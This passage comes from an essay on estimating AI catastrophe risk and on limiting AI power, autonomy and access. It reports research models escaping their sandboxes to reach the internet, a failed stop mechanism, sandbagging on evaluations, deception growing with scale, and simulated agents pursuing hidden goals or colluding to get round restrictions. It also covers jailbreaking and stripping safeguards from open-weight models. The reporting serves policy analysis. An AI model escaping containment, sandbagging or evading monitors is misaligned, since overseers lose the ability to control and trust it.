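| Righetti | A lone attacker causes an epidemic with over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% a year | 1.05% a year |
| Righetti's reviewers | The same | 0.1% a year | 0.6% a year |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | People cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% a year | 1.5% a year |

The different death thresholds matter little. About 95 per cent of the epidemics in Righetti's calculation would kill more than 100,000 people, so the higher threshold would lower the 0.15 per cent only to about 0.14 per cent. It matters more that the survey didn't restrict the question to lone attackers, which may be why its figures are higher. Righetti used answers from this survey to help set several parameters, so the agreement between the two sources is weaker evidence than it looks.

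The experts also estimated how far safeguards would reduce the risk in a scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median estimate was 1.25 per cent a year without safeguards and 0.4 per cent with them. The 1.5 per cent estimate was for a different scenario. The safeguards would require developers to keep the weights of the most advanced models private and protect the models against jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Major economies would also have to require companies that make synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

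AI has since met at least one of the survey's conditions. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team of virologists on the test, which most participants had not expected until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI has probably also met the condition of performing strongly on long written questions about biological risk. Nobody has shown that AI lets half of non-experts make a virus.

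In a later survey by the same institute, which began after o3's result, Parry and colleagues found a median of 0.3 per cent for a very similar event. We therefore can't conclude that experts now put the risk at 1.5 per cent. People who expected AI to pass the virology test only after 2030 may have pictured a much more capable system than o3, one that could also help with hands-on laboratory work. If so, passing the test may have been a poorer sign of danger than forecasters supposed.

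Laboratory results seem to be a more stable guide. Parry and colleagues asked what the risk would be if half of the novices in a future trial completed the core tasks, and the median answer was 1.3 per cent, almost the same as the 1.25 per cent in the earlier survey. But individual estimates varied widely. Before the respondents learned the results of the first trial, a quarter put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times as high.

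### SaferAI's cyber scenarios

Cyberattacks are far more common than biological ones, so an assessor can start from recorded losses. The nonprofit SaferAI has developed a general method for calculating the risks of AI, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of attack, from amateur email fraud to espionage by leading states. For each kind, they estimate

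annual loss = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the probabilities of the necessary steps, because an attack fails if any step fails. Each probability assumes that the attacker has completed the step before.

Moderate improvements add up quickly because their effects multiply. In an invented example, 200 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, a tenth of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim 2 million dollars, for an annual loss of 200 million dollars. If AI raised each of the four factors by half, the annual loss would be about five times as large (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1), or just over 1 billion dollars, although the average successful attack would still cost only 3 million.

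The researchers first estimated each factor for a world in which AI gave attackers no real help. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. They assumed that attackers could use all of the AI's abilities, having either got round its safeguards or altered an open-weight model. The results therefore leave out any reduction in risk from safeguards.

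The assessment required so many estimates that human experts could cover only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company, in which criminals lock up data and demand payment. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave 50 estimates, discussed them with the others and revised them. The researchers also simulated experts for all nine scenarios by instructing copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different kinds of specialist.

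In the scenario both groups covered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps multiply, so the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times those of the simulated experts.

It isn't clear which group was closer to the truth. Human specialists can also overestimate. In Parry and colleagues' survey, virologists predicted that 40 per cent of novices with AI would complete the laboratory tasks, but only 5 per cent did. The superforecasters knew less virology but came closer, predicting 16 per cent.

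### Which factors AI raised

AI at the level of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, according to the simulated experts. The largest proportional increase was in amateur email fraud, where AI can write convincing personal messages and collect information about victims. The estimates rose much further for an AI that could reliably solve every task in the two benchmarks.

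The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies. One explanation from the simulated experts was that the AI of the time would slow down or mislead such skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues point out that part of the fall probably came from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. The original ranges included a small chance of very large losses, and the simulated experts often lowered the average by replacing them with narrower, more even ranges. The fall is therefore poor evidence that AI makes these attacks less dangerous.

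None of the four factors was the main cause of the increase in every scenario, and a factor that mattered most in one could be unimportant in another. The number of attempts was never the most important, because the simulated experts thought that a shortage of equipment and the fear of arrest would still hold attackers back. The researchers calculated each factor's share of the increase by comparing the logarithms of the changes. For example, if AI quadrupled the chance of success and doubled the number of actors, the total would rise eightfold, and the higher chance of success would account for two-thirds of the increase (ln 4 / ln 8).

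This differs from Righetti's coaching scenario, in which more people became able and willing to attack but the average epidemic was no deadlier. A policy that only kept unskilled people away from AI would address much of the biological risk Righetti describes, but it would not stop criminals who already know how to attack from using AI to succeed more often or do more damage.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions yet. The numbers are also out of date. At the time, the best AI systems solved 55 per cent of the tasks in one benchmark and 12.5 per cent in the other. Systems have since improved so much that the estimates for an AI that can solve every task are probably the better guide.

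### What the two assessments leave out

Thousands of small thefts can produce the same expected annual loss as a small chance of one enormous attack, so that figure doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is. SaferAI's method is weakest for rare, very large attacks, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average, not how much attacks vary. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the total too low when a few attacks do most of the damage, and they recommend a separate model for extreme losses.

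Both assessments also cover only part of the risk from misuse. Righetti leaves out states, larger terrorist groups and weapons that don't spread from person to person, and so regards the result as closer to a lower bound on the biological risk. SaferAI chose its scenarios partly because similar attacks had been common. Murray and colleagues think this is reasonable for a forecast of the next 12 months, when new kinds of attack should be a small part of the total, but it would be much harder to defend for a ten-year forecast.

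Another gap is that the parameters can affect one another. More people would probably attempt an attack if it became more likely to succeed. Righetti allows for this with a rough doubling, but SaferAI leaves it out of the calculation. Under-elicitation or sandbagging could also lower the test scores, which would make all nine cyber scenarios look safer than they are. Murray and colleagues expect that the chance of this would matter more than any other parameter if they included it.

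In every scenario, the attacker is a person or group that intends the harm. Neither assessment includes an AI system that acts on its own. SaferAI believes its method could cover loss of control, since that also involves an actor, a series of steps and a measurable harm. However, it has tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks.

### Attempts to quantify loss of control

A few people have estimated the risk of loss of control, but none of their estimates has as much evidence behind each step as Righetti's or SaferAI's. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* comes closest in form. It divides the route to loss of control into six steps, each conditional on the earlier ones having happened.

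| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can affordably build AI that is highly capable, plans and understands power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build versions that don't seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over 1 trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
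| This ends with almost all of humanity permanently losing power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of all the steps gives about 5 per cent by 2070. Multiplying only the first four gives a 14 per cent chance of more than 1 trillion dollars of damage. The final figure is sensitive to small changes in judgement. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps would raise it from 5 to 12 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

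Other estimates give an overall probability without working through the steps. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of AI models with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The researchers' median was 5 per cent and their mean 16.2 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. The AI models mostly answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, and 88 per cent of all their answers gave loss of control as the main cause. Their agreement doesn't make 10 per cent more reliable, because the models learned from much of the same human writing and are likely to share its errors.

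*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly notes that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. It proposes estimating how likely each of the most promising methods of controlling AI is to work. This would supply a number that a calculation like SaferAI's needs: the chance that people fail to stop a system that has begun to act against their wishes.

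Researchers can't safely let a real loss of control happen to measure it, so *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes a risk score for AI models and a test of whether it predicts failures in contained simulations. In the simulations, systems might pursue hidden goals, undermine other AI agents or work together to get round restrictions. A score that predicted these failures could show which of two models was more dangerous. To estimate the yearly probability of catastrophe from it, an assessor would also need to know how often such situations arise in real use, how often people would regain control in time, and how much harm the system would do if they didn't.

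## Limiting power or autonomy

Limits on power and limits on autonomy reduce different parts of the risk. In the earlier example of an invented technology with a 6.0 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years, removing all its autonomy lowered the chance only to 5.8 per cent, because most of the risk came from misuse. Limiting its power enough to halve the share of events that exceed the threshold on every route would lower the chance to 3.1 per cent. For a technology whose main danger is loss of control, a limit on autonomy would reduce the risk much more.

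Limiting power usually loses more of a technology's benefits than limiting autonomy does, because the knowledge that helps a model design a pathogen may also help it design a vaccine. Limiting autonomy keeps that knowledge available and mainly makes the model slower and less convenient to use.

### When one builder is enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the most far-reaching case for limiting power in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow an AI through training and so can't choose its goals precisely. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks makes it pursue goals, but these may only loosely resemble what its developers wanted. They conclude that a superintelligence with such goals would take the resources people need to live, and that people couldn't stop it.

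If this is right, autonomy and access hardly affect the risk once a system is capable enough. Restricting the system's tools would not contain it for long, because it could get more by tricking or paying people. Restricting who may build one would not help much either, because a single builder is enough to cause a catastrophe.

How much access matters depends on how dangerous each system would be. Suppose that each superintelligence has an independent 90 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Restricting access so that only one is built instead of ten would lower the overall chance from almost 100 per cent to 90 per cent. If each had a 1 per cent chance, the same restriction would lower the overall chance from 9.6 per cent to 1 per cent and would be well worth the effort.

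Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on building superintelligence, which governments would enforce by controlling the chips that train AI. They suggest that nobody be allowed to keep more than about eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also ban publishing research that makes training more efficient. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that better algorithms halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months. If AI training improved at that rate, a fixed number of chips could do the work of 16 times as many after three years (2^(36/9)).

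Other people who take the danger seriously are much less certain of disaster. Carlsmith, whose six-step argument covers similar ground, put the chance at about 5 per cent by 2070 and later raised it to more than 10 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that even a very capable system does not necessarily have power. But the case for a limit doesn't require near-certainty, because few people would accept a 5 per cent chance of permanently losing control of the world in exchange for getting a technology sooner. Setting the limit is difficult in practice, since nobody knows at what level of capability the argument starts to apply. A limit based on it therefore has to be either very low or a guess.

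### Altman and Brockman's proposal

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed a milder limit. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, they call on AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

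Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

Companies already set their own capability thresholds, but one that stops at its threshold may lose ground to rivals that continue. OpenAI said that pausing its most advanced training in September had come "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Shared limits would reduce this disadvantage. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that September that no company could responsibly keep scaling up at full speed for much longer.

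Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't specify the first limit, who would check that companies kept to it or what would happen if one didn't. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, the education writer Stephen Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That would be fair if each company judged its own safeguards, but a movable limit might still stop a dangerous model if an outside body judged the safeguards. OpenAI has asked for such rules, at least in general terms. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for mandatory national safety requirements and shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

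### Perplexity as a yardstick

To share a limit, companies need a measure they can all use. Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed eight days earlier. A language model reads a text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n tokens that actually came next, then

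perplexity = e^(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, the same uncertainty as guessing between four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often use its logarithm, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a huge amount of text.

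Pachocki argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, and that other methods mainly put it to use. If so, falling perplexity could be a warning sign of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Pachocki, quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be. He also expects the main ways of checking a model's behaviour to work less well, so he wants companies to keep their models above an agreed perplexity until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

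There may not be much time to agree on one. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on code kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI would have taken 11 months to cross Pachocki's window at the old rate, but would take about seven weeks at the new one. The acceleration could partly be an artefact, since OpenAI acknowledges that it measured perplexity on a small amount of data.

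### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea of shared measures but sees three drawbacks in using pretraining loss as a limit. The most basic is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for doing well at tasks such as solving problems and writing code.

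The comparisons below use Anthropic's overall capability score. They come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

| OpenAI models | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | Roughly the same | 127 and 149 |
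| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A perplexity limit set between GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The Don't Worry About the Vase blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed most of the company's progress in that period. Such a limit would have been much more effective in 2026, when pretraining began to improve quickly again.

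Kaplan also objects that a company could easily game the measure by changing its training in ways that made the loss worse but left the model just as capable. Davidmanheim agrees that sabotaging the score on a particular set of texts would be trivial, but thinks most other plausible measures would be even easier to game.

Scores can also differ without deliberate gaming, because models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,500, their log-perplexities will be 0.9 and 0.6. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes them look closer to any fixed limit. Companies could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters. Gaming is harder to correct, because an inspector would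 have to see how the company trained the model.

The remaining drawback is that limiting one source of power could make loss of control more likely. If companies could not improve pretraining, they would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unwanted behaviour. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

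Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures would catch a model like o3. But tests of finished models cover only the abilities that someone thought to include, which is the problem Pachocki hoped to avoid.

Even a good measure might not slow progress for long. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that a company held at a limit would keep finding better training methods and could leap ahead once the limit moved. He would rather cap the computing power companies use. He also doubts that anyone will soon know how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If no one does, a limit that depends on such evidence would become either a permanent ban or a formality.

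### How Scientist AI would work

Limiting AI's autonomy could allow it to keep getting more capable. Bengio and colleagues propose a non-agentic system called Scientist AI. Its world model would produce theories that might explain the data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

Suppose a doctor asks whether a drug will help a patient. The system assigns probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent to two theories about the illness. The drug works nine times in ten if the first theory is true and two times in ten if the second is. The system would therefore put the chance that the drug helps at 62 per cent (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2). A system that picked the likelier theory would answer 90 per cent and be badly overconfident.

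Today's language models learn by imitating what people write and by being rewarded for answers that people like, so they can pick up deception and flattery. A Scientist AI would instead try to explain why people write what they do. If a manufacturer wrote that its drug was safe, the system would consider that the manufacturer might only want to sell it.

Bengio and colleagues also want to prevent the system from acquiring goals by accident. Its training would not reward it for any effect its answers had on the world, so it would gain nothing by steering events. It could also answer as if it did not exist or had no influence. This matters for questions such as who will win an election. A published forecast could help the candidate predicted to win, and a system rewarded for accuracy might learn to make its forecasts come true.

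"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" predicts that a Scientist AI would become safer with more computing power, because its training problem has a single best solution and more computing power brings the system closer to it. By contrast, the paper cites experiments in which current systems became more prone to deception as developers trained them with more computing power. The paper is a research plan, so its prediction still needs testing on a system as capable as the leading agents.

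Even if a Scientist AI worked as planned, people could misuse it. It would have no goal of starting an epidemic, but it might explain to someone how to start one. In Righetti's calculation, AI coaching alone made an epidemic seven times as likely. Bengio and colleagues suggest that another copy of the system could check each answer and withhold harmful ones, but anyone who could download and alter the system could remove that check. A limit on agency therefore has to come with some limit on access or on the system's knowledge.

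### Avoiding the dangerous combination

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes limiting AI systems that are highly autonomous, highly general (able to do many kinds of task) and highly intelligent all at once. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that the danger comes from this combination. People could still build what he calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of the three properties. For example, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins can be highly intelligent but narrow, and a chatbot can be intelligent and general while a person decides what to do with its answers.

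Aguirre would make developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable, so they would pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Those who build more limited systems would be protected from this liability, which would give developers a reason to leave one property out. He also wants hard caps on the computing power that companies use to train and run AI. A cap on training limits how capable a system can become, and a cap on running it limits how fast it can work.

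This approach would still allow many useful products, but it deals less well with misuse. A program that could only design pathogens would have little autonomy or generality, yet it could be among the most dangerous ever written. Aguirre thinks people can govern such risks the way they govern those of other powerful technologies.

Permitted systems could also be combined into a forbidden one. A company might connect a general chatbot to a dozen narrow programs that act without approval, and the combined system would have all three properties. Aguirre expects people to combine tools while keeping oversight, so a regulator would have to examine the whole system as well as its parts.

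### Whether tools stay tools

Autonomy may be hard to limit as power rises. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would be more useful to their owners than tools, because agents wouldn't have to wait for a person to approve and carry out each action. He argued that agents would also learn and reason better, because they could choose which data to collect and which calculations to spend time on.

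Suppose two online shops use equally capable AI to look after their computers, but only one lets its AI make repairs. When a fault occurs at three in the morning, that shop's AI fixes it. The other shop's AI writes a diagnosis that an engineer reads at nine. The second shop loses six hours of sales and will be tempted to let its AI make repairs too. People already behave this way with Claude Code. Experienced users let it act without asking far more often than new users do.

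Turning a capable tool into an agent takes little work. A programmer could write a loop that asks a question-answering system, such as a Scientist AI, which action would be most likely to achieve some goal, carries out the action, reports the result to the system and asks again. The system would need no goals of its own, because the programmer puts the goal in the question.

The jump in capability from GPT-4o to o3 partly supports Branwen's argument, because much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which trains a system to seek success at a task. But a model trained this way doesn't have to act autonomously. It can solve a mathematics problem and stop, and a developer can make it ask for approval before every action. The evidence suggests that power and agency often increase together, but it doesn't show that one requires the other.

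Bengio and colleagues respond that people can get many of the benefits without agents. For example, Scientist AI could estimate what each possible experiment would reveal, and a researcher could choose and run the most informative one. If people build agents anyway, Bengio and colleagues suggest that Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if the probability is too high.

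A guardrail would need a very strict limit on the probability of serious harm. If an agent took a million actions a year and the guardrail allowed any action with less than a one in a million chance of serious harm, the agent could still cause almost one serious harm a year on average. A limit of one in a billion would keep the average below one every thousand years, but only if the system could estimate such tiny probabilities reliably.

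This reply addresses the technical problem better than the commercial one. A guardrail takes time and money to run and would sometimes block harmless actions, so a company in a hurry might leave it out. Bengio and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which calls for great caution when a harm would be extreme and nobody knows how likely it is. That is a good reason for a government to require guardrails, but it won't by itself persuade a company whose competitors do without them.

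### Rules for autonomous weapons

Military competition makes limits on autonomy especially hard to agree on. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva decided on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

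Armies are moving ahead before the text is finished. According to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), the Pentagon wants to unite its drone programmes under a new command that begins work by 1 October 2027, more than a year before the experts have to finish. By then, some states may depend on weapons that the rules would restrict. Compliance would also be hard to check. An inspector can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may differ in whether their software waits for a person's approval, and an army could change that in minutes.

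### Cutting a model off from the internet

A developer can also limit a model's affordances without reducing its capability. OpenAI relied on such limits while training its most advanced models, but in September 2026 a research model gained limited internet access from an environment that should have kept it offline. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the mechanism for stopping the model also failed. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

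It was OpenAI's second pause in two months. On 18 August, Heath (2026) had reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was pausing some of its training after another unreleased model escaped its sandbox. Two escapes so close together are strong evidence that a developer can't assume a closed environment is secure just because it was designed to be.

In November, OpenAI described its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

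Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on what the model has already done. The Slammer worm initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, so a worm that fast could multiply about 17-fold (2^(35/8.5)) before the model stopped, and it could keep spreading afterwards. The 35 seconds also start only when someone gives the order, and a model that hid its activity could have been acting for hours by then. The automatic stop is meant to shorten this delay, but it also works only if the monitoring detects the escape.

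OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers document the risks and safeguards of each advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, the documents would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

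Limits like these are least of a drawback during training, when no customers are relying on the model. After release, customers want an agent that can browse the web, send messages and change files, and granting each of those permissions lifts a limit the developer had set.

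## Limiting access, and the danger of power in few hands

Once a model is on sale, its developer can still control who uses it and for what. These limits reduce the number of able actors, meaning the people or groups who could cause a catastrophe with the model, without changing its power or autonomy. Each kind of limit stops different people.

| Limit | Whom it stops | Who can still get through |
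|---|---|---|
| Withholding the model | Everyone outside the developer | Staff, thieves and anyone who builds an equivalent |
| Vetting users | Strangers | Insiders at approved organisations, and people who lie about who they are |
| Refusals and monitoring | Users who openly ask for help with something harmful | Users who disguise their requests or keep trying |
| Controls on physical materials | People with the knowledge but not the supplies | Laboratory insiders, and attackers who need only common supplies |
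| Export rules | Users abroad | Users at home, and foreigners who hide where they are or have their own models |

In the earlier example of a tool with a billion users, 10,000 people could carry out an attack, and someone tried about once every ten years. If suppliers' checks on customers cut the number of people who could get the materials to a tenth, there would be about one attempt a century. But this assumes that the checks stop attackers as often as they stop everyone else. If they turned away nine in ten honest amateurs but only half of the attackers, there would still be an attempt about every 20 years.

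Controls on materials and equipment work best when these are rare. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a DNA synthesis machine. The same approach would fail against his imagined "easy nukes", because they could be made from glass, metal and batteries, which are everywhere.

Refusals work much better with monitoring. Suppose a model refuses 90 per cent of disguised harmful requests. A user who can keep trying has a 65 per cent chance of getting an answer within ten tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and will almost certainly get one eventually. If each refusal carries a 20 per cent chance that the developer closes the account, the chance of ever getting an answer falls to 36 per cent (0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2)). The user could open another account, so monitoring also depends on how well the developer knows who its customers are.

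### Project Glasswing and Fable 5

Anthropic used several of these limits in 2026. In April, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Defenders in the programme found more than 10,000 flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic. The number they fixed would be a better measure of the benefit, since attackers can still exploit a known flaw until someone fixes it.

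On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. This limits access only to particular capabilities, so people who don't need them, such as accountants, lose almost nothing. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned a similar approach for Astra, releasing it broadly but at first limiting its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers.

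On 12 June, the American government imposed a much blunter limit, ordering Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. DW reported that the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm advises AI companies to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality.

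The government lifted the controls at the end of June. Fortune (2026) reported that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. During those weeks, the order kept out many honest users, including Americans. Nationality is also a poor guide to who would attack. The Justice Department blamed the anthrax letters on an American who worked in an army laboratory.

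### The withheld weaknesses in cryptography

Dangerous knowledge is harder to restrict than a model, because nobody can make a person forget a secret. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public.

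Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper describes two attacks that researchers found with Mythos Preview. One greatly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other works on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them helped designers without giving attackers much.

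The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now, and replacing it takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. If they had published the methods, attackers could have started work at once, while most organisations still used the old cryptography.

Secrecy is unlikely to protect anyone for long. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that others could do the same, and the companies note that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. Even the warning is risky, because attackers learn from it that there is something to find. Bostrom describes a harsher version of this dilemma, which the physicist Leo Szilard faced after he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Szilard wanted his colleagues to keep quiet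 about such work, but he could hardly persuade them without explaining the danger, and explaining it would spread the idea.

While the secret lasts, two companies and one government know about weaknesses that the rest of the world can't examine. A government could be tempted to use such knowledge for spying. It might also fail to protect the knowledge, as the National Security Agency did with the attack tool that later helped NotPetya spread.

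### Chinese open-weight models

When American companies restrict access to a model, they protect the public only until someone elsewhere releases a similar one. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was good at building complete cyberattacks by itself, as Mythos Preview had been five months earlier. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but American government testers also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks released so far.

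Zhipu gave defenders a short head start. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company released the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners.

On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on such models. Their Republican chairmen write that anyone can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They add that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of leading American models and copy their abilities. If so, restricting access to a model's weights does not fully protect its capabilities, because others can copy some of them from its answers.

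The chairmen also describe a series of break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

Much of the report concerns American businesses that use Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and good enough. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash thinks it would take six months to replace one model that is part of a larger system. Neither company paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures would not include this use. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports the committees' warning that removing such models later could take years and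 cost taxpayers billions.

But dependence and misuse are separate problems. A rule against using Chinese models might make American companies less dependent on China, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading one. The chairmen also want American developers to offer models that companies can download and adapt. These would compete with the Chinese ones, but users could remove the safeguards on these models too.

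One country's rules do little when many developers can take the same irreversible step. Suppose ten developers have a dangerous model and each has a 20 per cent chance of releasing the weights. The chance that at least one releases them is 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If a national law stopped five of them, the chance would still be 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵).

### The case for wide access

People who favour wide access argue that restrictions mostly hurt those who would make the technology safer, because defenders far outnumber attackers and are more likely to obey the rules. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of free software may never get onto a list of trusted organisations. With an open-weight model, the volunteer can search for flaws without permission, and a hospital can do so without sending private data to another company. Even Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can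 help defenders.

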